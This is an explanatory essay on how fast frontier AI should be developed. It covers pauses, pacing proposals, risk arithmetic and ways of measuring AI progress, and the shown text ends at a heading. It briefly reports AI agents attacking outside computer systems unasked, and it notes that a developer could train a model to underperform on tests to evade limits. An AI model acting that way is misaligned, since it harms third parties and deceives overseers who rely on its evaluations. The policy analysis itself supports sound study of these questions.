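# How fast should AI be developed? Setting a reasonable collective pace

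## What it means to set the pace of AI

The pace of AI is how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems improve. These systems, including those that companies have built but not released, are called the frontier. For most of AI's history, the pace resulted from research discoveries, investment and competition between companies, and nobody chose it. Setting a collective pace would require companies, governments or both to agree on how fast the frontier should advance and to hold one another to that agreement.

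Developing AI faster brings its benefits sooner, including new medicines and faster economic growth, but leaves less time to make it safe. The main danger in the debate is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Some people take the benefits and the danger equally seriously. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that companies must slow down. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

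### What speeds up and what slows down

A new AI model starts with research into better methods. The company then trains the model using those methods and a great deal of computing power. Its own staff use the model first, often for more AI research, before the company releases it to customers. Adoption happens more slowly, as people and firms change how they work. The frontier advances through research, training and internal use, so a rule about release or adoption may not affect its pace at all.

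Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how far a company's AI capabilities can advance beyond what it has released. In April, the company disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports both disclosures. A company in that position can withhold a model from the public for months while using it to help build the next one.

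Research can also slow while adoption speeds up, because both use compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If the company stops capability research, half of its compute is free for other uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, compute freed in this way should go either to spreading existing AI through the economy or to making further research safer.

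Customers would still lose something, because better models would reach them later. Cutting research also causes less delay than one might guess. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that, at full speed, needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts in every field. Halving the share of compute that goes to research lengthens this only to 22.1 months. The delay is small because research speed in the model rises with the square root of research compute, and because the company's total compute doubles every six months, so a slow developer reaches the later stages with more chips than a fast one would have had.

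### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers build AI of a given capability, without necessarily stopping. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that a single country can pace its own companies or several countries can do it together. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building, but would take the time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

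A pause is a period in which nobody advances capabilities, with an end date or a condition for ending. The best-known proposal was narrower. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key developer. Failing that, it asked governments to impose a moratorium, a legal suspension of the work. It proposed using the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and did not call for a halt to AI development in general.

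A six-month pause ends unless somebody extends it, but a ban has no end date and stays in force unless somebody makes the case for lifting it. In practice, the two overlap. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This prohibition would work like a long pause if those conditions could be met in three years, but would be permanent if they could never be met.

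### Why choose a pace together

Any company can slow its own AI development, and presumably would if it were frightened enough. But a company deciding only for itself may choose a faster pace than it would vote for if the vote bound everyone.

Suppose, for example, that three companies each own a business worth 100, and a catastrophe would destroy all three. A company that speeds up wins contracts worth 2, half from each rival, and raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The added risk is an expected loss of 1 for each company, because expected value weights each outcome by its probability and 1 percent of 100 is 1. The company that speeds up therefore comes out 1 ahead, whatever the others do, while each rival loses 1 in contracts and 1 in added risk. If all three speed up for this reason, the contracts cancel out, the probability of catastrophe rises by three points,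 and each company is 3 worse off than if none had sped up.

The result arises because each company bears only part of the risk it creates and fears losing business to the others. Gan finds both effects in a model of three laboratories, which take 18 months to get through the stretch described above when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Those figures come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

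The same logic applies between countries. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, describes a company that pauses alone as risking years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The last claim may be too strong, since in Gan's model a single laboratory's restraint lowers the danger somewhat, though by much less than a rule that binds everyone.

A pace the companies agree on among themselves is still not the pace a society would choose. The common rule in Gan's calculation maximises what the laboratories jointly stand to gain, but leaves out what customers gain from AI services and what everybody else would lose in a catastrophe. These omissions have opposite effects on the pace, so nobody can say in advance whether an industry agreement would be too fast or too slow for the public. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that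 democratic processes should decide, and not "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but companies went on training larger models. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

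Three years later the companies themselves took up the subject, because AI was doing a growing share of AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, and each advance speeds up the next. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

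Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers followed on 28 July with a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch and later 1,386, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and were not asking for a slowdown now.

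Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, went further and called for slowing down now. Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked other organisations' computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay lays out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

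- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that others can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

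*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in the early afternoon that the frontier needed pacing. In the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily if they meant it.

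The companies had agreed, but it was less clear what they had agreed on. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to acting on it. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The pact contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start".

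### Risk per month and risk per step

Slowing down feels safer, in the way that driving slowly does. Whether it is safer depends on where the danger comes from.

Risk analysts describe a danger that persists over time by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that the catastrophe happens during that period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over twelve months this adds up to 0.12, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

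The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in operation, and it grows with each month in which the AI could act against its developers' intentions. Step risk is the danger of moving to a more capable AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and it counts once per step, however long the step takes. Background risk is the death and disaster from causes other than AI that accumulate while people wait.

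Suppose four steps separate today's AI from some goal. Each step carries a hazard of 0.02, and each month of operation carries a hazard of 0.001. (Realistically, the hazard would rise with capability, but keeping it constant simplifies the arithmetic.) A fast developer takes a step every six months, and a slow one every twelve.

| Path | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
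|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 24 | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 9.9% |
| Slow, nothing extra learned | 48 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 12.0% |
| Slow, each step half as dangerous | 48 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 8.4% |

Slowing down by itself increases the risk, because the developer takes the same four steps and spends two more years exposed. In this example, the slow path is safer only if people use the added time to cut the step hazard by more than 30 percent. Safety research can also lower the hazard of operating each model, in which case a smaller cut in the step hazard is enough.

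Unlike a slower climb, a pause stops step risk for as long as it lasts, while state risk continues at the current level. In the example, a one-year pause adds 0.012 to the hazard, and the four steps still have to be taken afterwards. A hundred-year pause in which nobody learned anything would add 1.2, which is a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. For the limiting case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a civilisation stops for good at a level of technology where some constant danger remains, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

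The claim that speed does not affect step risk also depends on the monthly hazard rising in exact proportion to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with speed to some power ζ. With ζ = 1, a developer who goes half as fast faces half the monthly hazard for twice as long, so the total is unchanged. With ζ = 2, the monthly hazard falls to a quarter, so the total halves. ζ would be above 1 if running several risky experiments at once were more dangerous than running them in turn, perhaps because nobody has time to absorb the results of one before the next begins. Slowing down would then help a little even if safety research achieved nothing.

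Background risk looks small if one counts only natural threats to humanity's survival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds 0.0001 percent. The paper estimates that the same delay reduces AI risk by about 1 percent, ten thousand times as much. The comparison changes a great deal if one also counts ordinary deaths that better medicine might have prevented.

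The case for a slower pace depends heavily on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that nobody has measured it. Amodei thinks it was once close to zero and is now high. On this view, the 2023 pause made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

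## The paces proposed, from full speed to a halt

Most proposals fall into six groups, from no delay to a halt with no end date. They mainly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. How long people want to wait often depends on how much they expect safety research to achieve in the meantime.

### Full speed

People who want AI to advance as fast as possible usually argue that delay is harmful. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, though he does not favour full speed all the way. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a month's delay would mean about five million more deaths. Delay would also keep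 other people poor for longer than necessary.

The US government's objection to slowing AI down is mostly about China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration therefore accepts that AI has dangers but objects to rules strong enough to make the country lose its position.

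Andreessen's argument works only if waiting would do little to make AI safer. About eight billion people are alive, so a month's delay that lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million of them in expectation, more than the five million who would die because of the delay. The argument about China depends instead on a rival continuing to develop AI while the United States waited.

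### No special brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society already limits how fast AI can change it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. Somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then firms have to reorganise their work around the product. Factories took about forty years to get much out of electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine.

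Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put effort into resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. If criminals use AI to find security flaws, for example, defenders should use it to find and fix the flaws first. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because such policies concentrate power and leave everybody exposed if one of those organisations fails. They do not propose a delay or a general test that developers must pass before continuing.

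Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on AI having its large effects through adoption across the economy. That describes hospitals and factories better than AI companies. A company whose own models write most of its code, as Anthropic's do, does not need to persuade outside customers to adopt them, and its capabilities could rise quickly while everyone else adapts slowly. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, in which both sides agreed that AI with the full range of human abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will.

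### Fast, then a short pause

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who will soon die without the operation may reasonably accept a high chance of dying during it. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime. On many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI (AI that roughly matches people across the board) and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

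A late pause makes more sense than an early one if researchers learn most from the finished system. They cannot test a system before it is built, so they might learn less from a year's pause now than from a few months with AGI in the laboratory. The pause should end when waiting longer would lose more lives than further safety work would save. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, and it is usually zero when the initial risk is low.

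These results assume that superintelligence would transform medicine. They also assume the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine changes radically, so developing superintelligence can be a good bet for them even if it is dangerous. The answer can be quite different on the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of all possible future people. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile on that view if it lowers the risk of extinction.

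A late pause would also be hard to keep, because it would begin just when the company with AGI had the most to gain from using it, including to build more capable AI. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### As fast as safeguards allow

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay on limiting the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely, and that until then it should slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

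In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. They propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

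Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that Altman and Brockman do not say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair if each company judges its own proof that its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if developers really have to prove it, because a developer without proof would have to wait.

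A rule of this kind doesn't set a fixed delay. The delay could be close to zero if safeguards improve quickly, or last for decades if they stop improving. Amodei, however, would require a company that has built a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and would let a government agency lengthen the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time this would buy. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much slower pace, and gives these median estimates, with wide uncertainty around the longer delays:

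| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period would apply to every small improvement in a model. A six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. (Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.)

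These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. By Lifland's figures, the proposed waiting period would provide less than half a year. Other parts of Amodei's plan could add to that, including letting the government block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. But most of a one-year delay would have to come from those other parts, or from an agency that lengthened the waiting period.

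Some critics object to who is proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Giving a government the power to block models partly answers this concern. Someone must still judge whether a given set of safeguards is good enough, which is the hardest part, and the approach fails if nobody can do that reliably.

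### Ten years under an agreement

The AI Futures Project does not believe that one or two extra years would be enough, even if AI helps with the safety research. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

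Plan A is meant to address two dangers. People could lose control of AI, or, as *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains, a handful of executives, officials or states could gain a temporary monopoly over superintelligence. A slowdown that froze everyone else while one company kept its advantage would address the first danger but make the second worse. Plan A therefore makes AI research transparent and lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier.

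The two governments would verify each other's compliance and ban runaway recursive self-improvement. Research would continue on controlling AI systems and on alignment, which means getting them to pursue the goals people intend. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, a reader of the scenario likens the treaty to an arms control deal.

Plan A's ten-year delay applies to superintelligence, so less capable AI could still transform the economy long before 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

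Lifland also argues that, before there is a treaty, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. In either case, nobody should build AI that could end humanity until researchers know with high confidence how to do it safely.

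The case for the treaty depends mostly on two assumptions. The first, on which Lifland and Amodei differ most, is that alignment will take many years. The second is that dangerous AI progress needs large data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can find. If researchers discovered how to make the same progress with little compute, a country could break the treaty without anyone noticing. The least cautious parties would then gain a ten-year head start on the most cautious.

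### A halt with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom's summary, they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no time limit, though Bostrom thinks they would eventually build superintelligence, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help humanity through the transition.

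MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips to check that members complied. People could keep using today's AI. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

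The draft acknowledges its drawbacks. Members would forgo benefits from more capable AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and enforcement might create new opportunities for authoritarian power, although the drafters consider that danger smaller than the danger on the present course. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

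The halt also has supporters in Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which *Reason* magazine covered in November. The bill has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

The MIRI draft's halt and Plan A's ten-year slowdown would both let superintelligence go ahead once people know how to build it safely. Lifland names both as examples of deals worth negotiating. They differ in that Plan A has a target date and lets capabilities rise in the meantime, whereas the MIRI draft stops dangerous advances and sets no date.

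Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. This matters less to somebody who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, because if superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody would live to enjoy the benefits Bostrom hopes for, and a halt would not give them up. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a halt gives up a great deal. The case for an open-ended halt therefore depends on both a very high estimate of the danger and some confidence that governments can enforce a ban for decades.

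### What the public and researchers say

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the development of AI technology in the United States, 64 percent answered "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The "too fast" share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. The poll began twelve days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and the news coverage may have raised the "too fast" share.

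AI researchers were much more divided on a different question in an October 2023 survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, though most questions went to only some of them. The question was what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". They were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

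| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (39 percent) than slower (35 percent). About 70 percent of those who answered another question in the survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Many researchers probably wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress.

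The surveys are three years apart, and the researchers answered before AI was doing much AI research, so the results don't show that the public is more cautious than the experts. A researcher who was happy with the speed of AI development in 2023 could call the speed in 2026 too fast without having changed their mind.

The answer "too fast" also doesn't show how much slower people want AI to go. Someone who wants companies to wait two months between models gives the same answer as someone who wants them to wait ten years. They may also want different things slowed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was AI taking jobs, including his own. If existing AI can drive the trucks, he would need slower adoption, because delaying superintelligence would not help him.

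The AP-NORC question also doesn't mention the drawbacks of a slowdown. About half of the adults in the same poll said that promoting technological innovation should be a high priority for the government, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Some of them may think AI is moving too fast and still reject a delay that let China catch up. The researchers' question avoids that problem by having every project slow down together, but "somewhat slower" is still vague. To find out which pace people prefer, a poll would have to specify the length of a delay and a drawback, such as getting new medicines five years later.

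Someone who answers "too fast" could support any of the last three paces in this table, whose delays range from months to decades.

| Pace | Delay | Condition for going on | Premise it most depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed (Andreessen; largely the Trump administration) | None | None | Waiting adds little safety, or rivals would use the time to get ahead |
| No special brake (Narayanan and Kapoor) | None beyond the decades that adoption takes anyway | No general condition | AI has its large effects through slow adoption |
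| Fast, then a short pause (Bostrom) | Usually under ten years, and often none if the initial risk is low | More safety work would save fewer lives than waiting costs | Only people who already exist count, and AI would greatly lengthen their lives |
| As fast as safeguards allow (Amodei; Altman and Brockman) | Not fixed; about 2 to 5 months from Amodei's waiting period | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient | Safety research can catch up soon, and somebody can tell when it has |
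| Ten years under an agreement (AI Futures Project) | From 2030 to 2040 | High confidence in how to build superintelligence safely | Alignment takes many years, and inspectors can find the compute |
| A halt with no end date (Yudkowsky and Soares; the MIRI draft) | Potentially decades | Developers can build superintelligence safely | Catastrophe is otherwise very likely, and governments can enforce a ban |

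## Choosing a measure of speed

To halve the pace of AI, companies and governments would first need to agree on how to measure it. They could count what goes into a model, such as compute, or test what the finished model can do. Developers could game any of these measures. They have a reason to inflate test scores when selling a model, but a company close to a legal limit would prefer its model to look weaker than it is.

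### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a simple language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

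Developers can work out how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and inspectors can compare that figure with the number of chips and how long they ran. This makes compute a convenient measure for lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties.

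Compute is a flawed measure of speed because developers can get more ability from the same amount every year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a developer who stayed within a fixed limit could train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start.

Developers can also improve a model without making it bigger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assume larger training runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how OpenAI scaled up training tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model, while other kinds of training produced large improvements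 in reasoning.

A developer could get around a compute limit by training a small model on the answers of a large one and counting only the small model's training. To prevent this, a rule would have to count all the compute that contributed to a model, which means auditing how companies use it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). If a is 1, the predicted score is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it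 is two units higher.

Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this lets Epoch score a model that has results for only some of the tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Among models released up to early August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

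That uncertainty is large compared with the delays in some proposals. At 14 points a year, AI improves by about 1.2 points a month, while a single model's score could be off by 3 points either way. Regulators could use ECI to see whether the pace had halved over a year or two, but not to check whether a company had waited 60 days between models.

The score also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under these limits. If so, part of the faster progress on the other measures reflects which skills companies chose to train. The formula also sets the scale, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same gain in ability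 as a rise from 130 to 140.

A company could raise its model's score by training it on questions like those in the tests. It could lower the score by giving the model less time to think or by training it to underperform.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

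AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the method, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

Task length is easier to picture than an ECI score, but it becomes harder to measure as AI improves. To measure a horizon of one month, METR would need tasks that take a month, and would have to pay people to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

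Horizons on benchmarks may also be much longer than horizons at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into horizons. But benchmark tasks also usually have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, and real work often has neither.

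### How much AI research AI does

The share of AI research that AI does is the measure closest to people's worries about recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish this share, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute.

The share of research work that AI does and the speed of the research are different measures. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI does 80 percent of the coding almost instantly. People still have to do the other half of the project and a fifth of the coding, so the project takes 60 percent as long as before and research goes about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did 80 percent of everything, research would go five times as fast, and at 90 percent it would go ten times as fast. A company's share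 could therefore rise by a few points while its research sped up a great deal.

Companies also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts. If an AI model proposes an experiment and a person approves it, a company could describe the decision as human. Outsiders would need to see the company's internal records to check that description.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers go faster. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers saw the redacted evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

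### Loss and perplexity

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining alone, so lower is better.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 40 percent, their losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, which average 1.00.

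Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. An average loss of 1.00 per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.72, and a loss of 0.90 to about 2.46. At a perplexity of 2.72, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.72 equally likely tokens.

Equal falls in loss need not mean equal gains in ability, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't matter much. Suppose one token in a thousand is the key step in a proof. Raising its probability from 1 to 50 percent lowers the average loss by about 0.004. Raising the probability of every token from 50 to 50.2 percent lowers the loss by the same amount. The model might learn to complete the proof in the first case but hardly change in the second.

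How a company splits text into tokens also affects the average loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 100, the average is 1.00 when the company splits it into 100 tokens and 1.11 when it splits it into 90 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would avoid this.

### The acceleration of 2026

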